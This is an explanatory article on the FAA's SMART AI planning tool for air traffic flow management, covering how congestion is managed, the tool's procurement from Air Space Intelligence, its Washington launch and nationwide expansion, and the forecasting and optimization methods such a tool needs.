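# The FAA's AI tool for air traffic congestion and its launch in Washington airspace

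## How the United States manages air traffic congestion

On 21 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories), an AI-supported planning tool that combines roughly 200 streams of data to help traffic managers anticipate congestion (Ryan, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*, 2026). SMART is used in traffic flow management, the part of air traffic control that matches the number of flights to the capacity of airports and airspace. Passengers mostly notice traffic flow management when their departure is delayed even though the skies at their airport are clear.

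### Separation and flow

Separation, the better-known part of air traffic control, means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. Controllers do this minute by minute by giving pilots headings, altitudes and speeds. One controller or a small team handles each sector, or block of airspace. The standard distance on radar is typically 3 to 5 miles, according to Flying's *Separation Standards*. The FAA's manual for controllers, *Air Traffic Control* (2014), listed both preventing collisions and keeping traffic orderly as the system's primary purpose. PointSixtyFive's *Chapter 2. General Control* reproduces a newer wording, in which preventing collisions is the only primary purpose and the flow of traffic comes after it.

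Flow management aims to keep any airport or sector from receiving more aircraft than it can handle at one time. Most flow managers are trained controllers, but AOPA's *Traffic Flow Management*, a guide from a pilots' association, notes that many of them work nowhere near a radar screen. They also work further ahead than sector controllers. CANSO's *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM) Toolkit* (2026), from the trade body for air traffic services, puts airline scheduling and planning for big events more than a week before the day of operations. Managers develop a daily plan during the last week, then adjust to what happens on the day. If too many aircraft still turn up, the sector controller has to keep them apart by slowing, turning or holding them.

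### Who does what

A tower handles the runways and the air immediately around its airport. An approach control facility, or TRACON, handles flights climbing away from or descending toward one or more airports. The FAA's 22 en route centers handle flights for the rest of the journey, and each center divides its airspace into sectors. The Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, coordinates traffic flow for the whole country but does not separate aircraft.

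Every en route center has a traffic management unit, and so do some approach controls and towers. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities*, part of the agency's order on running its facilities, the units nearest the airport set an arrival rate, the number of landings the airport can take in an hour, and the en route center's unit plans how to meet it. A unit may adjust flows inside its own facility, but the Command Center normally has the final say on restrictions that extend into another facility's airspace. The FAA's *Chapter 18. Traffic Management National, Center, and Terminal* lets neighboring facilities agree on spacing of ten miles or less, for up to four hours, without asking the Command Center.

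Airlines have their own planners, called dispatchers, who work out a flight's route and fuel before departure and follow the flight until it lands. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) describes a team of dispatchers at Alaska Airlines who guide most of the company's roughly 1,500 daily flights from one office floor near Seattle-Tacoma International Airport. The FAA decides how many flights an airport or a stretch of sky will take, and airlines adjust their flights to fit those limits. An airline can also send the FAA a ranked set of routes, altitudes and speeds that it would accept for a given flight.

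### Why demand outruns capacity

US airspace handles more than 45,000 flights a day, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. When the FAA (2025) sought new flow management software, it listed severe weather, airport volume, runway closures and controller staffing among the reasons for delay.

Traffic volume depends partly on airline schedules. Airlines cluster flights at the hours when people want to travel, and at hubs they also time arrivals to connect with departures. As a result, more flights can be scheduled in an hour than the runways can handle, even in good weather. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in the agency's June press release *MODERN SKIES* (2026) that FAA staff knowingly manage thousands of scheduling conflicts every day.

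Weather is still the usual cause, and it need not be at the airport. Thunderstorms over one of the points where arriving flights converge can slow the whole stream even when the runway is dry, as AOPA explains to pilots who complain that they see only blue sky. Staffing matters because a center can relieve an overloaded sector by splitting it only if someone is available to work the extra sector.

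The FAA sets a traffic alert threshold for each sector, officially called the Monitor Alert Parameter. When the number of aircraft exceeds the threshold, software warns staff that the sector may stop working efficiently. The warning prompts staff to look at the problem but does not itself bar more aircraft from entering. Since 2018, the baseline threshold has come from a model of controller workload, described in the FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters*. Under the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, a traffic management unit can raise or lower the threshold as conditions change, for example during turbulence or after a navigation aid fails, but must tell the Command Center when it does. Units look at least an hour ahead, and the recommended range is 1.5 to 2.5 hours. After a red alert, the more serious of two grades, the unit tells the affected controllers what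 to expect and what it recommends.

### The usual remedies

Traffic managers first try to add capacity by redrawing sectors or changing how arrivals and departures are divided among the runways, because these measures disrupt airlines least. If that is not enough, they restrict traffic, and FAA policy calls for the least restrictive method available.

One common restriction is a "miles-in-trail" order, which sets a distance, say 20 miles, between successive aircraft bound for the same place and leaves gaps for other flights to merge. The FAA's *Section 1. General* tells traffic managers to prefer metering where they can, which means giving each flight a time to cross a given point. Managers can also reroute flights around a storm or a full sector, often along routes from a national playbook that the facilities have agreed on in advance. They can keep a flight low until it is clear of crowded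 airspace, or run an airspace flow program, which sets a boundary in the airspace and assigns flights time slots to cross it.

When an airport is the bottleneck, the FAA mainly uses a ground delay program, which holds flights at their departure airports because their destination cannot take them on time. A ground stop is stricter and keeps the flights it covers on the ground until the FAA releases them, usually within an hour or two. The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* gives a ground stop precedence over every other measure and requires managers to explore alternatives before using one.

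### A worked example

Suppose 40 evenly spaced flights are due at an airport between 5 and 6 p.m., and the airport can land 30 an hour. A flight arrives every minute and a half, but one can land only every two minutes, so each flight waits half a minute longer than the one before it.

| Flight | Due | Lands | Wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5:00:00 | 5:00 | 0 |
| 10th | 5:13:30 | 5:18 | 4.5 |
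| 20th | 5:28:30 | 5:38 | 9.5 |
| 30th | 5:43:30 | 5:58 | 14.5 |
| 40th | 5:58:30 | 6:18 | 19.5 |

At six o'clock ten aircraft are still waiting. The waits add up to 390 minutes, a little under ten minutes per flight. If only 20 flights arrive in the next hour, the airport can use its ten spare landing slots to clear the queue by seven. If another 40 arrive, the queue at seven is 20 aircraft long, the last flight waits almost 40 minutes, and the total delay comes to 1,580 minutes. Twice as many flights have produced about four times the delay, which is why a long peak causes so much more delay than a short one.

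A ground delay program takes the same queue and moves it to the departure gates. Software compares expected arrivals with the arrival rate, hands out landing slots, and adds delay flight by flight until demand equals capacity, as NBAA's *Ground Delay Program (GDP)*, from the business aviation association, describes. The FAA then subtracts each flight's travel time from its slot to get a departure time. If the 40th flight needs two hours in the air, it leaves at 4:18 rather than 3:58:30 and lands at 6:18 without circling. (This ignores taxi time.)

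Waiting at the gate costs the airline less than circling, though the delay is just as long. Cook and Tanner (2015), in *European airline delay cost reference values*, estimated that a 15-minute delay to an Airbus A320 cost the airline €450 at the gate, €660 while taxiing and €950 in the arrival queue, at 2014 prices and before knock-on delays to later flights. The difference is mainly fuel, along with wear on the aircraft, because passengers miss connections and claim compensation wherever the delay occurs. In the paper's tables, waiting in the air costs €33 or €34 a minute more than waiting at the gate, whether the delay lasts five minutes or an hour. If A320s flew all 40 flights in the example, circling would cost the airlines about €13,000 more in total.

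American figures are less direct because they are averages for all taxiing and flying, but they show how much airlines spend on fuel. *U.S. Passenger Carrier Delay Costs* (2025), from the trade association Airlines for America, puts fuel at $33.06 of the $100.76 that an average minute cost US passenger airlines in 2024. The FAA's *Aircraft Operating Costs* puts the share at nearly half in the year to June 2023, or $2,760 of $5,799 an hour. An aircraft parked with its engines off burns very little fuel.

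A flight also cannot easily absorb the delay by slowing down on the way. CANSO estimates that this takes up two or three minutes per hour of flight, so the two-hour flight above could absorb perhaps six of its nearly 20 minutes. It would spend the rest circling in airspace that other arrivals also need.

The drawback of waiting at the gate is that managers have to commit early. If they plan for a storm to last until six and it clears at 5:15, the flights that could now land are still hundreds of miles away, and landing slots go empty. So when the FAA expects the weather to improve shortly, it sometimes plans to hold aircraft in the air, where they are close enough to land when capacity returns. The success of a ground delay program therefore depends on the accuracy of the forecast. Even a perfect program leaves the 390 minutes in place. To eliminate them, the airport has to land more aircraft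 or the airlines have to move some flights out of the peak.

### The existing software and its limits

Traffic managers have been doing all this with the Traffic Flow Management System (TFMS), which predicts demand at airports and in sectors, issues the sector alerts, and supports delay programs and reroutes. Its weaknesses are well documented, mostly by the FAA itself.

*A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) examines how the FAA's Traffic Flow Management System (TFMS) issues congestion alerts. The system predicts the number of aircraft in a sector for each minute, and if a single minute exceeds the sector's threshold, the whole quarter-hour around it goes on alert. In one real prediction, for a sector with a threshold of 15 aircraft, seven of nine quarter-hours were on alert. A change of one or two flights could switch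 an alert off and then on again a minute later. The paper proposes issuing an alert only when at least three minutes close together exceed the threshold. In the busiest hour of the same prediction, this rule cut the time on alert from 60 minutes to 23. The paper predates the 2018 change to the thresholds, so alert counts may differ today.

The FAA's *Flow Management Data & Services (FMDS) Program Overview* (2022) counted 13 desktop and 44 web applications. They overlapped and worked inconsistently, and managers had to combine information from them by hand. The main site, in Atlantic City, performed only marginally at peak load. The backup in Oklahoma City had fewer functions and was a "cold spare", a system that staff must start up after the main one fails.

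In June 2026 the FAA made a broader criticism, saying that TFMS reacts to bottlenecks rather than predicting them and that staff have to work across numerous screens and spreadsheets. The agency was announcing a replacement and had strong reason to criticize the old system, but the 2022 slides already contained much the same complaint about scattered data. The criticism about prediction is too strong, since TFMS does forecast traffic, minute by minute, for the next few hours. The gap is more plausibly in the days and weeks before a flight, when airlines can still change a schedule. The replacement for TFMS is a data platform called Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS), and SMART is an enhancement within it that the FAA intends for that earlier period.

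### Washington's airspace

The FAA first used SMART around Washington, where three large airports sit close together: Ronald Reagan Washington National, Washington Dulles International and Baltimore/Washington International Thurgood Marshall. One approach control facility, Potomac TRACON, manages flights for all three. It also serves Richmond, Charlottesville, and several military bases and smaller airports. It is the fourth-largest facility of its kind in the country.

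A problem at Potomac therefore affects the whole region at once. Equipment there failed on 13 March 2026 and again on 27 March. Staff evacuated the building, some went to the hospital, and the FAA stopped flights. In April, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) and nine other members of Congress from Virginia and Maryland wrote to ask the FAA for the specific causes, since public reports had mentioned only equipment failure. Flow management can hold flights on the ground during such a failure, but it cannot replace the controllers who have had to leave.

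In 2023 a federal inspector general found that Washington Center, the en route center above Potomac, had 13 traffic management coordinators, though the FAA had authorized 21, Good Morning America reported. These coordinators do flow management, the work that SMART supports.

Most of the public attention to this airspace dates from 29 January 2025, when American Airlines Flight 5342 and an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the FAA for some of the failures that led to the crash (Kavi and Demirjian, 2026, *F.A.A. to Roll Out New A.I. Tool for Washington Airports*). A midair collision is a failure to keep aircraft separated, which is a different task from managing traffic flow. The two tasks are linked through the arrival rate, because the number of flights an airport accepts in an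 hour helps determine how busy its controllers are. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026), a bill text from March 2026, has sections on helicopter routes around Reagan National and on the airport's operational rates.

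## How the tool was bought, launched in Washington and extended nationwide

SMART became public in April 2026, when The Air Current, an online aviation news service, reported that the FAA was quietly developing an AI tool for traffic management and that Administrator Bryan Bedford was leading the work himself. Three companies were competing to build it: Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and businesses; Thales, a French maker of aviation and defense electronics; and Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a Boston startup. People familiar with the project told The Air Current that the tool could be running in some form before the end of the year.

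Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy first alluded to the project publicly on 17 April. He described software that would notify a controller of a conflict between two flights an hour and a half or two hours ahead, rather than 15 minutes, so that the controller could shift one path slightly. Duffy also spoke of small changes to departure times weeks in advance, according to the aggregator Particle.news, whose *FAA Moves Forward With AI Planning Tool for Air Traffic* summarizes April's coverage. By June, officials envisioned predicting airspace conditions up to six months out, Daleo reported in *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*.

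Two hours before a conflict, the FAA can reroute a flight that already has a crew and passengers, while six months before, it would be asking an airline to change its timetable. So far, the FAA has reported only uses close to the two-hour end of that range.

### The contest and the contract

By mid-June ASI was the favorite. Daleo's *FAA Reportedly Snubs Palantir, Thales for AI-Based Air Traffic Management* relayed a report by The Air Current that the FAA would probably choose ASI over its two larger rivals. ASI already sold Flyways, a related product that airline dispatchers use to plan routes. The company claims that Flyways manages more than 40 percent of US air traffic. "Manages" overstates its role, since dispatchers choose the routes and the FAA sets the limits. But if the figure is roughly right, ASI's software was already helping to plan a large share of flights before the FAA became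 a customer. ASI's other customers include the Defense Department and the parent company of Alaska Airlines, according to Bloomberg's *FAA taps Air Space Intelligence for AI traffic control tool* (2026).

The FAA announced the award to ASI on 22 June. The contract combines FMDS, which had been in planning since at least 2022, with SMART, which had been public for only about two months.

The FAA gave no reason in its press release for choosing ASI over the other bidders. ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, came closest to giving one when he said that the agency was adopting "commercially proven technology". Using an existing product would also help explain how quickly the project moved. The award came 66 days after Duffy's first public remark, and the launch came exactly 13 weeks later.

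Meanwhile, the FAA was relieving congestion by cutting flights outright. In April it ordered airlines at Chicago O'Hare to cut 300 daily flights, and in June it extended flight cuts at Newark and other New York-area airports, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules*. Airlines had been discussing SMART with the agency for months, and some privately worried about how it would choose which flights to move.

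### What the sums of money cover

Press accounts of SMART mention sums from $875 million to $30 billion. Only the smallest is the price of the ASI contract.

| Amount | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $12.5 billion | Summer 2025 | Money that Congress has already provided for modernizing air traffic control as a whole |
| About $12 billion | April 2026 | Duffy's estimate for the software phase of the modernization |
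| $10.2 billion | May 2026 | Further money that Duffy told Congress he needed, partly for software |
| $875 million | June 2026 | The 12-year ASI contract for FMDS and SMART |
| $30 billion | November 2026 | Further money that Duffy was by then seeking for the modernization |

The $12.5 billion came from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending law of 2025. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, calls it a down payment. The money helps pay for new radars, radios and telecommunications lines, and the FAA has hired a company to coordinate the whole overhaul.

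Duffy's $12 billion was an estimate of costs still to come and is separate from this appropriation, though the two sums are close. Fox News' *AI air traffic system promises fewer flight delays* presented the figure as the cost of the AI system itself, which is hard to believe because ASI is to build both SMART and FMDS for about a fourteenth of that amount. More plausibly, Duffy meant all the new software that the modernization needs, including flow management.

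On 19 May Duffy told a House subcommittee that he needed another $10.2 billion, according to *Hearing Report* (2026) from AAAE, the association of airport executives. Software was only part of that request, so either the April estimate had fallen or it included spending that he was not yet requesting. Over the summer PhocusWire, a travel industry news site, reported that advocates of the overhaul wanted at least $19 billion more. By November Duffy was asking for $30 billion, according to Hurt's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). These requests are all for the wider modernization, so they do not show that SMART itself has become more expensive.

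An FAA official told reporters on the day of the award that the contract's total cost was $875 million. MeriTalk and FedScoop put it at nearly $876 million, which looks like a rounding difference. None of these reports splits the sum between the two systems, so the cost of SMART alone is unclear. Spread evenly, the contract comes to about $73 million a year. It runs until about 2038, but the FAA wants to complete the transition to the new systems by the end of 2028, so the price presumably includes years of running and updating the software as well as building it.

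### From the June plan to the September launch

In June the FAA planned to focus its initial demonstration of SMART on en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Steve Fulton, a senior certification advisor and technical pilot at the agency. He said the demonstration was on track for September. Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* reported that the FAA would then expand as it validated the process.

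Airliners at that height are at or near cruise. A 24,000-foot limit would largely have left out approach control facilities such as Potomac TRACON.

The FAA announced a geographic limit in September. The limited operations involved flights at Washington's three main airports, according to Pope (2026) in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route*. Neither Pope nor Ryan, who covered the launch on the day it happened, mentions an altitude limit.

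The two boundaries are compatible. A flight from Dallas to Dulles is above 24,000 feet for most of the way, and the FAA could reroute it there without changing its descent into Washington. The FAA has also described its later expansion in terms of en route centers, not approach controls. The early work may therefore have stayed mostly in high airspace, as Fulton had said, but only for flights using the three airports, though this is an inference. Whether it stayed there matters for safety because a change to a cruise route hundreds of miles away affects Washington's controllers much less than a change to the order or number of arrivals.

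As late as 18 September, three days before the launch, neither the FAA nor ASI had announced that Washington would be first, according to Airways Magazine's *FAA Prepares to Field SMART in Washington in First Operational Deployment*. The Wall Street Journal, citing government and industry officials, had named the Washington area the day before and added that a nationwide rollout would follow. The FAA had promised only that operations would begin in the fall. National use was therefore part of the plan from the start, but it was unclear when it would come and what the FAA would need to see first.

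### What "limited" meant in practice

The launch also limited who used the tool. FAA specialists at a SMART center in Washington study the data and send recommendations to the Command Center. The Command Center passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. Airlines can then accept or decline a new route. According to this November account, sector controllers do not operate SMART themselves, although in April Duffy described a controller receiving the notice directly.

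SMART's tasks are less clear. Airways Magazine's *FAA's SMART Rollout Targets Congestion Before Aircraft Leave the Gate* cites a September Reuters report that the FAA would first use SMART to reschedule flights cancelled by bad weather, and might later use it to coordinate schedules and trajectories before departure. In its June announcement, the FAA had spoken much more broadly of preventing delays days, weeks and even months ahead.

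Politico also described a reduced plan. In a report of 18 September, it called the rollout "more modest" and said the change had eased weeks of confusion in the industry. LampLighter (2026) reposted the report on a news forum as *Inside Airlines' Panic as FAA Pushed New AI Tool*.

But official descriptions stayed broad. On 15 September Bedford told a House appropriations subcommittee that SMART worked by adjusting departure times, routes and the times flights reach certain points along the way. At the launch, the FAA promised better airspace management and flight scheduling in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*.

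On 10 November the FAA said that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, with an average saving of time and fuel for each. Pope and Ryan give no count of cancelled flights that the FAA had rescheduled with SMART. To reschedule a cancelled flight, an airline needs a new time, an aircraft and a crew that is still within its legal working hours, whereas a reroute keeps the flight in the schedule and changes only its path. Either the FAA changed its first use of the tool after talking to Reuters, or it used it for both tasks and published figures only for reroutes.

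SMART had changed the paths of very few aircraft by the time of the announcement. The 180 reroutes in the 50 days after the launch average fewer than four a day, out of the country's tens of thousands of daily flights. Traffic managers may have looked at many more recommendations than they used, so the number of reroutes is a poor measure of how much time they spent with the tool.

SMART also appears to have gone into use before the platform it belongs to was ready. PhocusWire reports that SMART will use FMDS as its main database once FMDS is running, and that the FAA does not expect to finish the transition until the end of 2028. The FAA therefore probably launched an early version in September that worked with the existing systems. That fits the FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, which describes a cloud-based planning layer that works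 alongside those systems.

### From Washington to all 22 centers

In October the FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami regions, Hurt reported. Together with Washington, they form a continuous block of airspace down the southeastern coast, so the FAA could consider most of the route between Washington and Florida as a whole. Moving a flight out of one center's airspace usually puts it in a neighbor's, so a planning tool is more useful when both centers take part.

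The clearest figures for a busy day come from Atlanta. Delta told Hurt that on 4 November FAA facilities in the area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, and that 29 Delta flights took SMART-generated reroutes around weather. SMART therefore moved more flights in Atlanta that day than it did nationwide in an average week. This suggests that use was very uneven, with bursts in bad weather and little in between. The 86 percent acceptance rate could mean that the recommendations were good, that managers were not examining them closely, or that the specialists in Washington had already removed the weak ones. The figures cover only one day and come from an airline that supports the program, so they are not enough to show which explanation is right.

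On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centers. By then it had been using the tool in four regions for at least ten days and at most about six weeks. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) presents the nationwide extension as following the September launch in Washington and does not mention the October expansion to four regions. Someone who read only about the announcement could easily think that the FAA had gone from one region to the whole country at once.

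Extending SMART to all 22 centers probably took less installation work than it might seem. SMART runs in the cloud, and the specialists who work with it sit in Washington, so the FAA could send the centers recommendations without first putting new equipment in each building. But the expansion meant that more local managers might receive a recommendation and have to judge it, so the practical work lies largely in training and procedures, about which the FAA has said little.

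Even with national coverage, ASI's work is unfinished because FMDS still has to replace the old system. The long-range planning that the FAA advertised in June also depends on more than ASI's software. Philip Mann, a consultant who spent 17 years at the FAA, told PhocusWire that the two systems will reach their full capabilities only when new aircraft tracking, better weather detection and fiber-optic lines are also in place. He was optimistic about the system but thought it unlikely that all of this would be ready by the end of 2028.

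### The 90-day evaluation

The FAA had planned a 90-day evaluation of SMART. If the period began with the launch on 21 September, it ends on 20 December. The October expansion came within the first 40 days, and the announcement of national use came on day 50.

On 9 October, day 18 of the 90-day evaluation, more than two dozen lawmakers had sent a letter calling for a pause. They asked for details of the evaluation and of the standards that SMART would have to meet before the FAA used it nationwide. *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* (Ryan, 2026) summarizes their concerns as safety testing, controller training and oversight. The agency did not address their questions about testing and training when it announced the expansion a month later.

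The dates show that the FAA decided on national use without waiting for the full 90 days, but they don't show why. The agency may have set a standard in advance and decided that SMART had met it early, or it may be continuing the evaluation with all 22 centers included. It may also never have intended the 90 days as a condition for expanding, in which case the lawmakers read more into the period than the agency meant.

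One reasonable argument for expanding early is that a larger area produces evidence faster. At the pace of the first 50 days, the FAA would have had only about 320 reroutes to study by 20 December. Managers can also turn down recommendations they dislike, so the agency could scale back its use of SMART far more easily than it could undo a change to radar or radios.

But the missing 40 days include Thanksgiving, one of the busiest travel periods of the year, and the start of winter weather in much of the country. If the FAA had waited, it could have seen how SMART and its staff handled heavy holiday traffic in four regions before involving the other centers. By not waiting, it also gave up most of its chance to compare centers that were using the tool with centers that were not, one of the simpler ways to find out whether SMART reduces delays.

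Lawmakers also objected to the national deployment, according to the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. SMART already covered the whole country in early December, when about two weeks of the original 90 days remained.

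## How the tool turns data into a recommendation

SMART estimates how many flights will want to use each airport and block of airspace, compares that with how many each can handle, and proposes changes where demand is too high. FAA staff then review the proposals. The FAA has described these steps in general terms but has not published SMART's models, so outsiders cannot check how the software gets from data to a recommendation. In their letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers complain of "little transparency" about how the agency tested the AI and built it into air traffic control. But researchers have worked on the same problem for decades, and their standard methods show what any such tool has to do.

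### The data

Ryan reported at the launch that the roughly 200 data streams include weather, flight paths, traffic flow and controller staffing. The FAA fact sheet also lists airline schedules, airport capacity, airspace conditions and "operational constraints". The number 200 is not very informative by itself, because wind forecasts for different altitudes could count as one stream or many.

Schedules, flight plans and aircraft positions help predict demand, while weather, runway closures and staffing help predict capacity. Staffing determines whether a center can split a busy sector, so traffic it handled comfortably on Tuesday may be too much on Wednesday. Software that used only flight plans and weather would not account for this difference.

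The FAA also wants airlines and its own staff to work from the same information. According to the fact sheet, they often plan from different data and on different timelines, and may not discover a conflict until the flights are at the gate, taxiing or in the air. For example, three airlines might each make a reasonable plan to send flights through the same gap between two storms, but the gap may not have room for all of them.

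Bedford complained in May that no FAA facility could see the whole national airspace "in a unified way", Rose reported. The existing system, TFMS, already covers the whole country, so he presumably meant that staff have to combine information from separate applications.

### How SMART relates to FMDS

The FAA said in its June announcement that FMDS, the platform SMART is part of, would use flight plans, airline schedules and live position updates to estimate traffic and capacity limits, both now and in the coming hours. SMART would use that data to coordinate schedules and trajectories before aircraft depart.

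On an earlier page about FMDS, the FAA described its scope as equivalent to the existing requirements for TFMS. FMDS therefore began largely as a way to provide the same functions on modern software, and much of what is new comes from SMART.

The division between SMART and FMDS has since become less clear. The FAA's *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*, a page last updated in June 2026, describes FMDS as having "real-time predictive modeling" that can steer flights around local storms. In June the agency listed such reroutes under FMDS and schedule coordination under SMART, but the results it has published for SMART are reroutes. SMART may be doing some work now that FMDS will take over once FMDS is finished, or the FAA may be using the better-known name, SMART, for whatever ASI software is already running.

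FMDS consists of microservices, which are small programs that each do one job and exchange data with the others. In principle, this lets the FAA add a tool such as SMART, or replace one part, without rebuilding the rest. *User Feedback-Informed Interface Design for Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)* (Abdulhak, Carvette et al., 2024) describes work by a team from the University of Michigan and Delta Air Lines on the screens that people would use. The team called the interface a key technical gap because it connects the data to traffic specialists at both the FAA and the airlines. A manager who cannot see the traffic and weather behind a SMART recommendation has to look them up elsewhere or take the recommendation on trust.

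### Predicting traffic and capacity

The basic way to predict a trajectory is to combine the flight plan with the aircraft's usual climb and cruise speeds and the forecast wind, then calculate where the aircraft will be each minute. Software does this for every flight and counts how many trajectories cross each sector at a given time. If the count is above the sector's threshold, the software flags an overload.

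SMART is meant partly to improve trajectory prediction, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. Machine learning can help by using data from past flights to correct the basic calculation. Developers give a model the flight plans, weather and airport queues for many past flights, along with the actual times those flights took off and crossed each sector. Training adjusts the model until its predictions are as close as possible to the actual times. The model might learn, for example, that the last evening departure from a certain hub usually leaves 20 minutes late because it waits for connecting passengers. Developers can predict capacity similarly, by training a model on past weather and the number of aircraft that landed at an airport each hour.

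Past data can also mislead. The FAA restricts traffic on stormy days, so its records show fewer flights in the affected sectors than airlines wanted to send there. A model trained on those records without correction would learn that storms reduce demand, when they mainly reduce capacity, and would underestimate the congestion that managers need to prevent. Developers can avoid this by training the model on the original schedules and flight plans.

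The FAA does not say which of SMART's steps use machine learning. In its fact sheet, the agency says only that SMART analyzes its inputs "using AI", which could refer to the trajectory predictions, the capacity estimates, the choice of recommendations, or all three.

Some of the most useful data comes from airlines, which often know before the FAA does that a crew or an aircraft is running late. The FAA already lets them send data from the airport surface to TFMS, partly so that future versions can better predict departure times, trajectories and demand.

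Canada uses a comparable tool every day. NAV CANADA, the company that runs the country's air traffic control, launched a proof of concept by 2020 and now uses its Digital Twin–Sector Performance Optimizer for cruising altitudes at all its area control centers. NAV CANADA built the digital twin, a virtual model of real operations, from historical data. The tool simulates scenarios and offers recommendations up to 30 hours ahead.

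Bedford used the same term in April, when he said that all three bidders for SMART had built "true digital twins" of US airspace, according to *Get SMART: FAA Picks ASI for Predictive Air Traffic Management*. With a digital twin, planners can test a change before proposing it. They move a flight to another route, recalculate the sector loads, and check that the change has not overloaded the next sector. TFMS can already model a traffic restriction before the FAA imposes it, so SMART would have to improve on this by predicting more accurately or by comparing many more alternatives than staff could test by hand.

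### How errors grow with time

Forecasts are less accurate further ahead, and in the last few hours before a flight reaches a sector, much of the error comes from its departure time. If the forecast headwind is 10 knots too low, an aircraft already cruising at 450 knots reaches a point two hours away about 2.7 minutes late. A flight still at the gate can easily leave 20 minutes late, and nearly all of that delay carries over to every sector on its route.

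This is why even a two-hour forecast is difficult. When the software makes the prediction, any flight that will enter the sector less than two hours after takeoff is still on the ground, including every flight on short domestic routes.

Errors in predicted entry times have a large effect on sector counts. Suppose the software predicts that a flight will enter a sector in the middle of a certain quarter-hour, and that its errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The chance that the flight enters in that quarter-hour falls quickly as the errors grow.

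| Standard deviation of the error | Chance of entering in the predicted quarter-hour |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 7.5 minutes | 68% |
| 15 minutes | 38% |
| 30 minutes | 20% |

Early and late flights partly cancel out, so the total for a sector is more predictable than any single flight, but it is still uncertain. If 30 flights each have an even chance of being in a sector during a certain quarter-hour, the expected number is 15. If their errors are independent, more than 18 will turn up about one time in ten, and fewer than 12 equally often. A manager who sees only 15 cannot tell how much room to leave, so a range would be more useful. A storm increases the uncertainty because it delays many flights together, and their errors no longer cancel.

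Capacity forecasts can also be wrong, because they depend on the weather. A few hours ahead, forecasters can often say roughly where thunderstorms will form. Several days ahead, they can give the risk for a region but can't say which arrival route will be blocked at five o'clock. Months ahead, planners have little more than the usual weather for the season.

Officials and contractors have described SMART as working at all of these distances.

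| Time ahead | Who described it | What a forecast can rely on | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2 hours | Duffy, April | Aircraft positions, filed flight plans, short-range weather forecasts | Routes, departure times, arrival order |
| Hours or days | FAA at the September launch | Schedules, regional weather forecasts, staffing plans | Departure times, routes, some cancellations |
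| Weeks or months | FAA, June | Published schedules, seasonal averages | Airline timetables |

The longest lead time came from Frank Matus of Thales, one of the losing bidders. In FLYING's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026), he described the FAA's vision as predicting conditions from six months to hours before a flight.

A six-month forecast is believable for schedules but little else. If airlines schedule 40 arrivals in an hour at an airport that can land 30, planners can see the overload in the timetable half a year ahead, with or without AI. They can't know in May whether a storm will block a route on a particular afternoon in November. A tool could at most estimate how often such storms occur and how much slack the timetable needs. NAV CANADA's 30-hour limit suits its purpose of planning each day's operations. It also seems a more realistic guide to how far ahead software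 can usefully advise on individual sectors.

Neither the FAA's fact sheet nor its June announcement gives an error figure for any forecast horizon. Such figures would show fairly directly which of these claims SMART can meet. The FAA could calculate them by storing each forecast and comparing it with the actual traffic.

### Choosing which flights to change

Once software predicts an overload, it has to choose among many ways of relieving it. Researchers usually treat this as an optimization problem, choosing delays and routes that minimize the total cost while keeping every sector and airport within its capacity in each period. *The Air Traffic Flow Management Problem with Enroute Capacities*, published by Dimitris Bertsimas and Sarah Stock Patterson in 1998, sets out a well-known version that calculates when each flight reaches each sector. The version below is easier to read because it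 chooses among complete timetables for each flight. There is no public evidence that SMART uses either one.

$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_{f}\sum_{k} c_{fk}\,x_{fk}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k} x_{fk} = 1 \quad \text{for every flight } f,$$

$$\sum_{f}\sum_{k} a_{fkst}\,x_{fk} \le C_{st} \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } t,$$

$$x_{fk} \in \{0,1\}.$$

The symbols have these meanings:

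- $f$ is a flight, and $k$ is one of its options, meaning a route together with a departure time.
- $x_{fk}$ is the decision. It equals 1 if the plan gives flight $f$ option $k$, and 0 if not.
- $c_{fk}$ is the cost of that option in delay and extra fuel.
- $s$ is a sector or airport, and $t$ is a period, such as a quarter of an hour.
- $a_{fkst}$ equals 1 if option $k$ would have flight $f$ using $s$ during period $t$, and 0 if not.
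- $C_{st}$ is the capacity of $s$ in period $t$.

The first line adds up the cost of the whole plan. The second requires exactly one option for each flight, and the third keeps every sector and airport within capacity. The last line rules out fractions, since a flight cannot take half of one route and half of another.

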